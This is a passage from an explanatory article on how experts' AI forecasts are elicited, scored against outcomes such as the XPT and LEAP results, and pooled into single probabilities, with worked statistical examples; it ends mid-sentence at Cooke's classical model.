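The participants in the 2023 study considered one crux at a time, so Rosenberg and colleagues could not tell how people would react if several surprising things happened together. A conditional tree deals with this. An expert starts with one crux, gives the chance of each answer, and then does the same for a later crux on each branch. At the end of each path, the expert gives the chance of the main event. If the second crux is whether AI will pass professional tests in ten sample occupations by the end of 2029, the academics' tree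 for Part A might look like this.

| Week-long software projects by 2028 | Ten occupations by 2029 | Chance of this path | Part A on this path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 12% | 65% |
| Yes | No | 8% | 15% |
| No | Yes | 8% | 30% |
| No | No | 72% | 5% |

If we multiply the last two numbers in each row and add up the results, we get 15%, the academics' original forecast. In this tree, success on software alone would leave them at 15%, so they would need to see AI succeed in other occupations before changing their minds much. But trees quickly become too large for people to fill in, because two yes-or-no cruxes make four paths and ten make 1,024.

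In *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues tested whether interviews built around such trees produce better questions. They interviewed 21 AI specialists and three superforecasters, who came up with 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then said how each answer would change their forecast of human extinction from AI. On average, the interview questions that would resolve by 2030 were about nine times as informative as popular AI questions from two forecasting sites. This result rests on eight people's predictions about their own reactions, and specialists might have ranked the questions differently.

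### Disagreement or uncertainty?

When the answer is a quantity, organisers can measure how much of the total variation comes from disagreement. Suppose three experts forecast the percentage of office tasks that AI will be able to do in 2030. Their average expectations are 20, 40 and 60, and each expert's own uncertainty has a standard deviation of 15. The total variance has two parts:

- **Within experts.** Each expert's variance is 15² = 225, so the average is 225.
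- **Between experts.** The overall average is 40, and the experts are 20, 0 and 20 points away from it. The average of the squared distances is (400 + 0 + 400)/3, or about 267.

The total variance is 492, of which about 46% comes from the experts' own uncertainty and 54% from disagreement between them. If discussion brought all three to 40, the standard deviation of the combined forecast would fall from about 22 to 15. It would fall further only if the discussion also made the experts more certain.

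Murphy and colleagues found an almost even split in LEAP, 49% and 51%. An official who saw only the spread of the panel's medians would miss about half of the variation. The split is also only as accurate as the experts' estimates of their own uncertainty, which tend to be too small. If the three experts should have given standard deviations of 22.5 instead of 15, their own uncertainty would make up about 65% of the total.

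### Disputes about capability and disputes about consequences

Karger and colleagues used the same idea when they surveyed economists and AI specialists to find out why forecasts of AI's economic effects differ so much. The economist Tom Cunningham had argued in 2025 that people disagree mostly about how quickly AI will improve, not about what it would do to the economy.

To test this, the researchers first asked each person for the chance of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. Then they asked for forecasts of economic outcomes, both under each scenario and without assuming any scenario. The economists' median forecasts were as follows.

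| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | No scenario assumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth of the US economy to 2030 | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% | 2.5% |
| US unemployment in 2030 | 5% | 5% | 6% | 5% |

The economists disagreed widely about how fast AI would progress. A quarter of them gave slow progress a chance of 17% or less, and another quarter gave it 60% or more. But this disagreement affected their growth forecasts only slightly. Forecast growth is about 0.6 percentage points lower in the slow scenario than in the moderate one, so moving 43 points of probability from moderate to slow lowers expected growth by only about a quarter of a point. They disagreed more about growth in the rapid scenario, where the middle half of forecasts ran from 2.9% to 4.5%, a range of 1.6 points.

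The researchers then split the total variation in the economists' growth forecasts for 2030 into four parts.

| Source of variation | Each economist's own uncertainty | Disagreement between economists |
|---|---|---|
| Which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 0.3% |
| What growth will be in a given scenario | 78.7% | 16.1% |

Disagreement about growth in a given scenario was about fifty times as large as disagreement that came from different views of AI progress. The other outcomes showed the same pattern. In the forecasts for labour force participation in 2050, disagreement about participation in a given scenario made up 40% of the variation, while different views of AI progress made up 0.2%. The economists' written reasons, which help to explain this, included arguments about how long firms take to adopt a technology, shortages of energy and chips, ageing populations and how governments would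 respond.

The method probably understates how much of the disagreement is about capability. The researchers combined the slow and moderate scenarios for this calculation, so if two economists disagreed about which of those to expect, that counted as a disagreement about consequences. The estimated effect of combining them, a quarter of a point of growth, is too small to reverse the finding for 2030. The researchers also acknowledge that people who chose the same scenario may have imagined different systems. Many assumed faster progress in thinking tasks than in robotics. The survey form also displayed historical figures prominently, which may have pulled everyone's forecasts towards normal growth.

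The study probably included few people with the most extreme expectations. Karger and colleagues note that Dario Amodei has suggested unemployment could reach 10% to 20% within five years. The median economist expected 6% in 2030 even if AI progress was rapid. Getting Amodei and the economists to agree on when AI will reach a given ability might therefore settle only part of their disagreement about jobs.

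### Part A or Part B?

The same method works for the scaling question. The laboratory group gives a 40% chance that a qualifying system will exist (Part A) and an 80% chance that, if it does, it will be based on current approaches (Part B). The academics give 15% and 40%. The organisers can see how much each part matters by swapping one group's forecast for the other's, one part at a time.

| | Part A from laboratories | Part A from academics |
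|---|---|---|
| **Part B from laboratories** | 32% | 12% |
| **Part B from academics** | 16% | 6% |

The groups' answers to the full question, 32% and 6%, are 26 points apart. Replacing the academics' Part A with the laboratories' raises their answer by 10 points if they keep their own Part B, and by 20 points if they have already adopted the laboratories' Part B, for an average of 15. The same calculation for Part B gives 6 and 16 points, for an average of 11. So the groups disagree about both parts, and Part A accounts for about 58% of the gap.

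The two disputes need different evidence. For Part A, organisers should look for cruxes about what AI can do, such as the software projects above. For Part B, the crux might be whether the next large gain in capability depends on something outside the list of current approaches.

Two participants in the 2023 study, given the aliases Gus and Ume, disagreed in this way, though about superintelligence. Gus, a sceptic, doubted that scaling up existing models would be enough and expected the field to need new conceptual breakthroughs. Ume, from the concerned group, also rejected the idea that more computing power alone would be enough, but thought that a clever combination of existing ingredients would be if computing power kept growing. Both would probably have ticked "unlikely" in the AAAI survey, but they could have given opposite answers on Part B, since many combinations of existing methods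 count as current approaches.

### Opponents who publish what they share

Some public opponents have begun to look for common ground outside formal studies. Boeree, in *Anti Debate Daniel Kokotajlo and Dean Ball on AI Policy*, describes an event where Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who expects fast progress, debated regulation with Ball, a policy analyst. After a conventional debate, each had to make the best case for the other's view, attack their own, and look for a solution that combined the two. The format resembles the paired calls of 2023, but it collected no forecasts, so nobody can measure whether either of them changed their view.

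A written exchange in the magazine *Asterisk* in November 2025 is more useful to forecasters because it lists predictions that both sides share. Kokotajlo led *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over its own development within a few years. *AI as Normal Technology*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that AI will spread slowly, like electricity. They and their colleagues agreed that AI will probably soon reach the ceiling of most existing benchmarks, that it may still regularly fail at mundane tasks, and that strong AGI may not arrive this decade. They also agreed that AI will behave like a normal technology until strong AGI exists, and that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if it arrived soon.

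Both sides expect high benchmark scores, so high scores in 2027 won't show who is right. Repeated failures at mundane tasks won't either, at least for a while. The remaining disagreements are about how soon AI will be able to do a whole job without help. Organisers could ask both sides how likely this is by specific dates.

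## Checking the forecasts against what happened

Nobody can score a forecast for 2050 yet, but many shorter forecasts have come due. The largest set comes from the XPT, whose 169 participants worked through 172 questions in 2022. By September 2025 the organisers knew the answers to 38 of them. They describe the scores in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

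AI progressed faster than either group of participants expected. The table shows the probability each group had assigned to the actual results on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
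| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts were more accurate on the AI questions, but across all the resolved questions they and the superforecasters were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Most of the 38 questions were about other subjects, such as nuclear weapons and clean energy, so the experts' lead on four AI questions had little effect on their overall accuracy.

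The participants made the opposite mistake on clean energy, where they overestimated progress. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture at least 30 times as much as the machines actually captured. The participants were therefore not simply cautious about all new technology.

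Educated members of the public scored far worse than the participants, at 1.82 standard deviations below their median. But individual participants did no better than two simple algorithms, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The organisers attribute this to the questions, many of which were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly.

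The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecast. There is weak evidence that the median beat the no-change algorithm, and no evidence that it beat the trend. A government that pays for a panel should therefore ask for a trend line beside the panel's forecast, to see what the experts added.

### One surprise under two scoring rules

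The Olympiad result shows how much the choice of scoring rule can matter. The main alternative to the Brier score is the logarithmic score, which is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. It is zero for a perfect forecast and more negative for worse ones. Like the Brier score, it is proper. The last two rows of the table below are invented.

| Chance given to Olympiad gold | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
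|---|---|---|
| 8.6% (domain experts) | 0.835 | −2.45 |
| 2.3% (superforecasters) | 0.955 | −3.77 |
| 0.1% | 0.998 | −6.91 |
| 0% | 1 | minus infinity |

The Brier score can't get worse than 1, so it barely separates people who thought the event very unlikely from people who thought it nearly impossible. Lowering the forecast from 2.3% to 0.1% worsens the score by only 0.04. The logarithmic score depends on the ratio between probabilities. The experts' probability was 3.7 times the superforecasters', so their score was 1.32 points better, and dividing the superforecasters' probability by 3.7 again would worsen their score by another 1.32 points.

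The difference between the Brier and logarithmic scores matters most when a tournament has many questions about unlikely events. A forecaster who answers 0.1% scores slightly better than one who answers 8.6% each time the event doesn't happen, and much worse when it does. Under the Brier score, it takes about 22 questions where the event doesn't happen to make up for one where it does, compared with about 50 under the logarithmic score. If a tournament had 31 such questions and one of the events happened, the forecaster who always answered 0.1% would beat the one who always answered 8.6% under the Brier score but lose under the logarithmic score.

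The choice of scoring rule matters less for the real groups. The superforecasters, who gave 2.3%, would catch up with the experts, who gave 8.6%, after about 17 cases in which the event didn't happen under the Brier score, and about 20 under the logarithmic score.

An official who would ignore a 0.1% risk but prepare for a 9% one has good reason to prefer the logarithmic score, because it heavily penalises a forecast that would have left them unprepared. But it also makes the ranking depend on tiny probabilities, which are the answers that the format changes most. A panelist who writes "1 in a million" loses 13.8 points if the event happens, while one who writes "1%" loses 4.6, even though the two may have felt equally doubtful. Organisers can limit this by raising every answer below some floor, such as 0.1%, to that floor. They should set the floor before anyone answers, and publish both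 scores.

### LEAP's first results

LEAP is newer than the XPT, and the Forecasting Research Institute does not appear to have published an overall accuracy score for it yet. But several of its forecasts can already be checked against events.

In late 2025, the median expert on the panel expected the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, the panel's figure for 2030, on the problems from one quarter of 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The institute says the question will resolve at 33% or higher.

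A reader of that article pointed out that the test is small. The quarter's set has 15 problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five. When the panel answered, the four best models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. A model with a true success rate of 14% would solve five or more of the 15 by luck about 5% of the time, and the chance is greater when many models try and only the best result counts. The forecast was probably still much too low. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the best score at the end of 2025 was 53%, which would be eight problems out of 15.

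In spring 2026, the median expert expected METR's record time horizon for software tasks at 80% reliability to rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. The Mythos preview, which METR added during the survey, reached 3.1 hours, so more than four-fifths of the rise expected over eight months happened within three weeks. The outcome depends on the best model at the end of December. In October, Todd, a panel member who had predicted 6 hours, thought his forecast was on track.

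The panel's forecast about mathematics was further off. In August and September 2025, LEAP asked for the chance that AI would solve, or substantially assist in solving, a Millennium Prize Problem. The respondents included 277 experts (Forecasting Research Institute, *Wave 2*, 2025), who gave a 60% chance by 2040 (Murphy and colleagues). Todd writes that AI seems to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven, in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven, followed in November, also with AI.

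The panel's 60% forecast looks respectable when scored as a yes-or-no question about 2040, with a Brier score of 0.16. But if an event has a 60% chance of happening over 15 years, and the chance is the same every year, it has only about a 6% chance of happening in the first year. If it does happen that year, the 6% forecast gets a much worse score of 0.88. Organisers who ask only about a distant deadline can therefore miss a large error about timing. They should ask for probabilities for several dates and score each one.

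Other forecasters did no better. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that in summer 2026 top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem that year. ESPAI's respondents were further off. In the 2023 round they expected the event in 2050, according to VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*. In the December 2024 round, which had more than 1,000 respondents, the median estimate for a problem of this kind was about 2054, later than in the previous round even though AI was improving quickly.

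AI Impacts still described the results of that round as "coming soon" in October 2025, and by the time Todd cited them in October 2026, AI had apparently solved one of the problems. A survey of a fast-moving field is much less useful to officials if its results take more than a year to appear.

A median forecast that is off by 28 years doesn't by itself prove bad calibration. A researcher whose median is 2054 may also have given a 5% or 10% chance of the event happening by 2030, and events with a 5% chance sometimes happen. Todd's article gives only the median, so readers can't tell how surprised the typical respondent should be.

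One of LEAP's questions shows how the wording can decide whether a forecast looks right. In spring 2026, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. The Forecasting Research Institute ruled that this didn't count because the models had already been released. Most officials would probably say that what they had feared or hoped for had happened.

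Later results will arrive slowly because the June and July 2026 wave asked mostly about distant outcomes, such as life expectancy in 2100 and deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050, and often about what would happen if AI progress were slow or rapid. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* includes one exception, a question about how much US chatbot users would have to be paid to give up AI for a month in 2026. The median expert said about $450, which researchers could check with an experiment within weeks.

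### Forecasts that were close, or too fast

Todd concludes that almost everyone underestimated AI progress over the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, AI experts did better, and company leaders were a little too optimistic. This conclusion supports Todd's own argument, made in March 2025, that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, but he also criticizes his own forecasts. In August 2025 he expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely difficult math problems, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The best score had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

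He traces his early errors to two mistakes about trends. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he set many of his forecasts about halfway between the faster trend and the older, slower one, but the faster trend continued. He also treated a rise from 2% to 4% as smaller than one from 10% to 20%, although both are doublings and so are equal on a logarithmic scale. Extending the trend did well in the XPT, but a forecaster still has to choose which years to fit the trend to and which scale to use.

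At least one of the misses Todd lists may be partly the organisers' fault. Most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%. This may be the LEAP question that gave a baseline of 2% when it should have been about 4.1%. If so, forecasters who thought they were predicting a doubling were predicting almost no change.

A different group forecast benchmark results much more accurately. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey in which 421 people forecast, about a year ahead, the state of AI at the end of 2025.

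| Benchmark | Best score when the survey began | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

Two of the five medians were almost exactly right, and one was too high. Most of these forecasters had joined through a newsletter or posts on X, and half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. They were probably more familiar with AI benchmarks than a typical superforecaster, and more inclined to expect fast progress. They also had some help from OpenAI's o3 model, which was announced around the time of the survey and raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%.

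The same people did worse on what AI would do outside the laboratory. They expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, and it reached $30.4 billion. They expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did. They gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for its models on cybersecurity, 65% on autonomy, and 30% on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The average Brier score on these questions is about 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% every time, though three questions are too few to judge by. The organisers had to drop a fourth question, on persuasion, because OpenAI removed the category.

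Some forecasts overestimated the pace of progress. The scenario *AI 2027* included many checkable figures. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimate that by early 2026 the measurable quantities had moved at about 65% of the pace they had predicted. They raised this estimate to about 75% in July. They were grading their own work, though Todd's range of 70% to 90% is similar. But their revenue forecast was too low: they predicted that the leading company would be earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

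The errors vary with the subject and the group. Superforecasters and many experts underestimated how fast AI would improve on benchmarks and in mathematics. Nearly everyone underestimated how fast revenue would grow, though Todd thinks his forecast for the end of 2026 may prove too high. Most forecasters, including Todd, were right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

### How much a few misses can prove

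Alexander calls AI an anomaly because good forecasters have underestimated its progress every year, while their techniques work well in other fields. Some of the experts he spoke to don't think there is a problem. Deciding between these views takes more data than you might expect.

In the XPT, superforecasters gave probabilities of 9.3%, 7.2%, 20.1% and 2.3% to four AI results that later occurred. If the results were independent, the chance of all four happening would be about 1 in 32,000, and calling the superforecasters well calibrated would be absurd. But the results were closely related. The same laboratories built the systems with the same methods, and a model that is better at reasoning tends to improve on all four tests. At the extreme, if one breakthrough would produce all four results, their joint chance could be as high as that of the least likely one, 2.3%, or about 1 in 43. That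 would still be a bad miss, but a person who makes many forecasts should expect a few like it.

Even without this complication, it takes many questions to judge calibration. Suppose a forecaster says 70% on a set of questions, and the organisers want to know whether such events really happen 70% of the time or only 60%. With 38 questions, the share that happen would have a standard error of 7.4 percentage points, so a true rate of 70% could easily produce a result of 60%. If the organisers accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and want an 80% chance of spotting the difference, the number of independent questions they need is

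((1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4) + 0.84 × √(0.7 × 0.3)) / 0.1)² ≈ 181.

Showing that one person is a better forecaster than another takes longer. If the true rate is 70%, someone who always says 70% beats someone who always says 60% by an average of only 0.01 in Brier score. On any one question, the first forecaster's score is either 0.07 better or 0.13 worse. By the same standard, the organisers would need about 660 questions to detect the difference. Bosse and colleagues give this need for large samples as a reason for generating questions automatically. The same problem arose when Wilson compared professional forecasters with AI systems in summer 2026. The gap was so small relative to the variation between questions that chance alone would produce one at least as large about 94% of the time.

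Correlated questions provide much less evidence about calibration than independent ones. If the errors on any two questions have a correlation of *r*, then *n* questions are worth about *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones. Four AI benchmarks with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 1.6. Even with a correlation of 0.1, 181 questions are worth fewer than 10, and adding more can never raise that above 10. An organiser who keeps adding benchmarks in the same year will learn very little more about calibration. Questions about different years and different kinds of outcome, such as prices, laws and laboratory hiring, help much more.

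The case against the forecasters is somewhat stronger because similar errors have occurred more than once. *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), by the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt, reviews forecasts for MATH and MMLU that he commissioned in 2021. After one year, scores were in "the far right tail" of the forecasts, higher than forecasters had thought at all likely. Sarma and colleagues note that by the second year machine learning researchers were better calibrated, but superforecasters still guessed too low. The XPT participants answered in 2022, and LEAP's panel made its forecasts in 2025 and 2026.

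These forecasts come from separate groups in separate years, so it seems likely that generalist forecasters underestimate progress on AI benchmarks. But the misses are still related, because computing power grew rapidly throughout those years. If that growth slows, equally cautious forecasts could be accurate. Writers are also more likely to collect forecasts that failed dramatically than ones that were roughly right, so a list of misses like Todd's can't show how often forecasters miss.

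### Does accuracy next year say anything about 2050?

The XPT's organisers hoped that scores on short-run forecasts would show whose long-run forecasts to trust. They divided participants into quartiles by accuracy and compared their estimates of various risks by 2100, including extinction. The correlations between accuracy and estimated risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

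In the XPT, accurate short-run forecasters didn't share a view of the long run, so an official can't use short-run scores to choose between worried and unworried forecasters. This result is often taken to mean that skill at short-run forecasting doesn't carry over to long-run questions, but the XPT can't show that, because nobody knows yet which long-run forecasts are right.

The short-run scores are also noisy, which pulls any correlation towards zero. Suppose true forecasting skill had a correlation of 0.3 with people's views on risk, and only a quarter of the variation in scores came from skill. The organisers could then expect to see a correlation of 0.3 × √0.25 = 0.15, about the smallest they could distinguish from zero with a sample of 169 people. A moderate relationship could therefore have gone undetected.

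The survey that Epoch AI analysed showed a similar pattern for timelines. People who expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030 were slightly less accurate on the 2025 questions than people who expected this later, but the difference was not significant.

Epoch AI offers a good reason why benchmark questions might fail to separate the two groups. Some people have long timelines because they expect slow progress on benchmarks, while others expect fast progress but think benchmarks are a poor guide to real work. Someone of the second kind who agrees with the optimists about every score will be just as accurate as them and still name a date decades later. Organisers who want short-run questions that bear on the long-run dispute should therefore ask about use as well as benchmark scores, for example whether firms replace a whole job with AI.

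The next evidence will come in 2030, when more XPT questions close. They include Nick Bostrom's verdict on AGI, labour force participation in OECD countries, and the share of US GDP from software and information services. The organisers can then check whether people who forecast well over three years also do so over eight. Eight years is still much shorter than the decades that AGI timelines cover. Sarma and colleagues recommend frequent tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months ahead, with separate records for researchers, superforecasters and markets. They regard using these records to judge longer-range forecasts as an open problem.

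### How panelists changed their minds

We can also judge forecasters by how they respond to new evidence. In LEAP, 264 experts and superforecasters answered the same question about the Technological Richter Scale in summer 2025 and again in spring 2026. The average level they expected rose by 0.20 for experts and 0.39 for superforecasters, but the Forecasting Research Institute found a rise of only 0.07 among the public.

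The average changes were small, but individual answers moved in both directions. About 74% of the experts and superforecasters stayed within one level of their earlier answer, 15% became more impressed by AI by more than a level, and 11% became less impressed by more than a level. Some of this movement is probably noise, because people asked the same question nine months apart don't remember exactly what they wrote.

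The share of experts who thought AI most likely to be a "technology of the century", like electricity, rose from 38% to 53%. Superforecasters most often chose "technology of the decade", like credit cards, in 2025, but by 2026 their most common choice was also "technology of the century", with 43%.

Superforecasters therefore moved towards the experts, and about twice as far as the experts moved. This fits the XPT, where superforecasters' AI forecasts had been further off than the experts', so they had more to correct. The larger shift may also help explain why superforecasters now give slightly earlier dates than the experts for AGI and for eight-hour software tasks.

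One upward revision doesn't show that anyone reasoned badly. As with the crux questions, a forecaster who can predict which way their next revision will go should make that change now. So if the panel's average rises again at the third and fourth measurements, that would suggest its members react too slowly to news. Two measurements aren't enough to tell, and the latest came before AI solved any Millennium Problem. If the institute asks the question again, it should compare how far people moved after those proofs with how surprising the proofs should have been, given their earlier forecasts. For example, a panelist who had given a proof by 2026 a 5% chance would need to explain why they left their other forecasts unchanged.

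## Combining lab and academic forecasts into one

An official setting a budget may need a single probability, even if the experts have produced two. In the running example, which uses invented figures, the laboratory group gives the full scaling question a 32% chance and the academics give it 6%. The combined forecast can be anything from 7% to 24%, depending on how the organisers pool the two.

### Several answers from two forecasts

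The simplest pooling rules are the median and the arithmetic mean, which is the sum of the forecasts *p*₁ to *p*ₙ divided by *n*. Organisers can also use a weighted mean, *w*₁*p*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*p*ₙ, where the weights add up to 1.

The geometric mean of odds uses a different scale. The odds of an event are *o* = *p*/(1 − *p*), so a 20% chance has odds of 0.25. Organisers multiply everyone's odds together and take the *n*th root:

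*g* = (*o*₁ × *o*₂ × … × *o*ₙ)^(1/*n*)

The pooled probability is *g*/(1 + *g*), where *g* is the geometric mean of the odds. This is equivalent to averaging the log odds, as Neyman (2024) explains in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*. The rule gives forecasts near 0 or 100% much more influence than an arithmetic mean does. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) gives the example of two forecasts, 1% and 10%. If the lower one drops to 0.1%, the arithmetic mean falls only from 5.5% to 5.05%, but the geometric mean of odds falls from 3.2% to 1.0%.

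Extremising means pushing a pooled forecast away from 50%. Organisers do this by raising *g* to a power greater than 1 before converting it back to a probability.

For the scaling question, the labs' odds are 0.32/0.68 = 0.471 and the academics' are 0.06/0.94 = 0.064. The square root of their product is 0.173, which gives a probability of 0.173/1.173, or about 0.15. Raising 0.173 to the power 1.5 gives odds of 0.072, or a probability of about 0.07.

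| Rule | Pooled forecast |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean, or median of the two group figures | 0.19 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.15 |
| Geometric mean of odds, extremised by a power of 1.5 | 0.07 |
| Weighted mean, 0.7 for laboratories and 0.3 for academics | 0.24 |
| Weighted mean, 0.3 for laboratories and 0.7 for academics | 0.14 |

These differences can change a decision. Suppose that preparing for such a system costs $10 million and saves $60 million if it arrives. Preparing is worthwhile if the chance of arrival is above 10/60, or about 17%, so the official should prepare if the organisers use the arithmetic mean, but not if they use the geometric mean of odds. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026) prove in *Every pooling rule has its world* that, for any two forecasts, both means fall on the same side of 50%, so checking which rule is more often on the right side of 50% wouldn't help to choose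 between them.

Taking the median causes no obvious problem here because there are only two figures, but the median of all 200 individual answers would depend mostly on which group was larger. Suppose all 80 laboratory staff give higher figures than all 120 academics. The median is then halfway between the 100th and 101st lowest answers, which both come from academics. With 120 laboratory staff and 80 academics, both would come from laboratory staff.

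Organisers also have to decide whether to pool the forecasts before or after multiplying the two parts of the question. The laboratories gave 40% for Part A and 80% for Part B, and the academics gave 15% and 40%. Averaging each part first gives 27.5% and 60%, which multiply to 16.5%, whereas multiplying first and then averaging gives 19%. The results differ because Part B matters only if a qualifying system exists. The laboratories think this is much likelier, so their Part B forecast should count for more. Weighting each group's Part B by its Part A gives (0.40 × 0.80 + 0.15 × 0.40)/(0.40 + 0.15), or 69%, and multiplying that by 27.5% gives 19% again. It is simpler to multiply first and pool afterwards.

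### Shared and private evidence

How to combine forecasts depends on how much evidence the forecasters share. Suppose two people start at 50%, and each moves to 80% after studying some evidence. If they studied the same evidence, the second forecast adds no information, so the combined forecast should stay at 80%. If their evidence was independent, their odds should be multiplied, as Tammet and colleagues show. Each has odds of 4 to 1, so the combined odds are 16 to 1, or 94%.

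For two forecasts, multiplying the odds is the same as taking the geometric mean of the odds and squaring it, which is extremising by a power of 2. A power of 1 (no extremising) suits forecasters with identical evidence, and a power of 1.5 is a compromise for forecasters whose evidence partly overlaps.

The arithmetic mean is correct when the forecasts describe alternative cases, only one of which applies. For example, an official might think the laboratories and the academics are equally likely to be the one group that understands how AI improves, and trust that group to have the right probability. That official should use the arithmetic mean, 19%.

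Laboratory staff have private evidence, such as results from unreleased models, which is a reason to extremise the combined forecast. But they and academics read the same papers and use the same public systems. Exchanging reasons in a good anonymous discussion gives them still more shared evidence, so extremising afterwards counts the same evidence twice.

The 7% figure has a more serious weakness, because it assumes a starting point of 50%. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) uses the example of a region where it rains on 20% of days. If the average forecast for tomorrow is 30%, the forecasters have seen evidence that makes rain likelier than usual, so organisers should raise the forecast, not lower it. With base odds *b* and pooled odds *g*, the extremised odds are *b* × (*g*/*b*)^*d*, where *d* is the power. If a sensible starting point for the scaling question were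 10%, a power of 1.5 would raise the pooled 15% to about 18% instead of lowering it to 7%. Nobody knows the base rate for an event like this, so organisers can't even be sure whether extremising should raise or lower the forecast.

### How the rules did on resolved questions

*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) proves that the arithmetic mean's Brier score is never worse than the average of the individual scores. On the scaling question, the mean of 19% would score 0.017 better than the two groups' average score, whether or not the system arrived. However, in the paper's experiments with five runs of an AI forecaster, averaging the log-odds worked better than averaging the probabilities, though the paper doesn't prove that it should.

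*Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* (Sevilla, 2021) compared the rules on 899 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. These are the Brier scores (lower is better).

| Rule | Every forecast counts equally | Recent forecasts count more |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.138 | 0.122 |
| Median | 0.134 | 0.121 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.130 | 0.116 |
| Same, extremised away from 50% | 0.126 | 0.111 |
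| Same, extremised away from 36% | 0.120 | 0.106 |

The geometric mean of odds beat the arithmetic mean, and extremising improved it further. But giving recent forecasts more weight improved the arithmetic mean by 0.016, twice as much as switching to the geometric mean of odds did. Organisers who repeat a survey may therefore gain more by dropping old answers than by refining their formula.

The two best rows somewhat overstate the benefit of extremising, because they rely on information nobody had beforehand. The 36% is the share of these questions that turned out yes, and for extremising away from 50%, Sevilla chose the power that fitted the results best, about 1.5. A power fixed in advance did almost as well. It came from *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2021), which shows that for large groups a factor of about 1.73 gives the best worst-case result, provided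 each extra forecaster adds less new information than the last. The proof is about estimates of quantities, and Neyman told Sevilla that organisers should ideally derive the factor from data. The data don't narrow the factor much, since *Aggregating forecasts* describes a study of geopolitical questions in which the best factor was somewhere between 1.16 and 3.92. A power of 1.73 would lower the pooled 15% on the scaling question to just under 5%, below even the academics' forecast.

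*Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2022) uses four years of forecasts from a geopolitical tournament run for US intelligence to investigate why the rules work. It divides forecasting error into bias, random noise and missing information. For untrained people working alone, the arithmetic mean improved the Brier score by 0.07 by reducing noise, but lost 0.02 of that gain, largely because averaging pulls confident forecasts towards 50%. A method closely related to the geometric mean of odds avoided almost all of this loss.

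A more complex method, which usually extremises, did even better when people worked alone. It did worse than simple averaging when nearly everyone belonged to the same team, because it treated leftover noise as private information. Among superforecasters, the differences between the methods were small and not statistically significant.

These researchers think that forecasters of distant events are often about equally ignorant, so they have little private information to extract. They recommend giving forecasters relevant base rates and then averaging their forecasts on a scale like log-odds. Their longest-range forecasts were made about two months ahead, so applying this advice to forecasts for 2030 is a guess, but a reasonable one.

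### Cooke's classical model

Every rule so far can treat all forecasters as equally good, which can make the combined forecast less accurate. In a tournament on the success of new ventures, *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) found that combining the best human judge with the best AI model gave less accurate rankings than the model alone, and that adding weaker judges often made the rankings worse. But the researchers knew which judges were best only after the results came in.

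Roger Cooke's classical model tries to identify the better judges beforehand. It works as follows:

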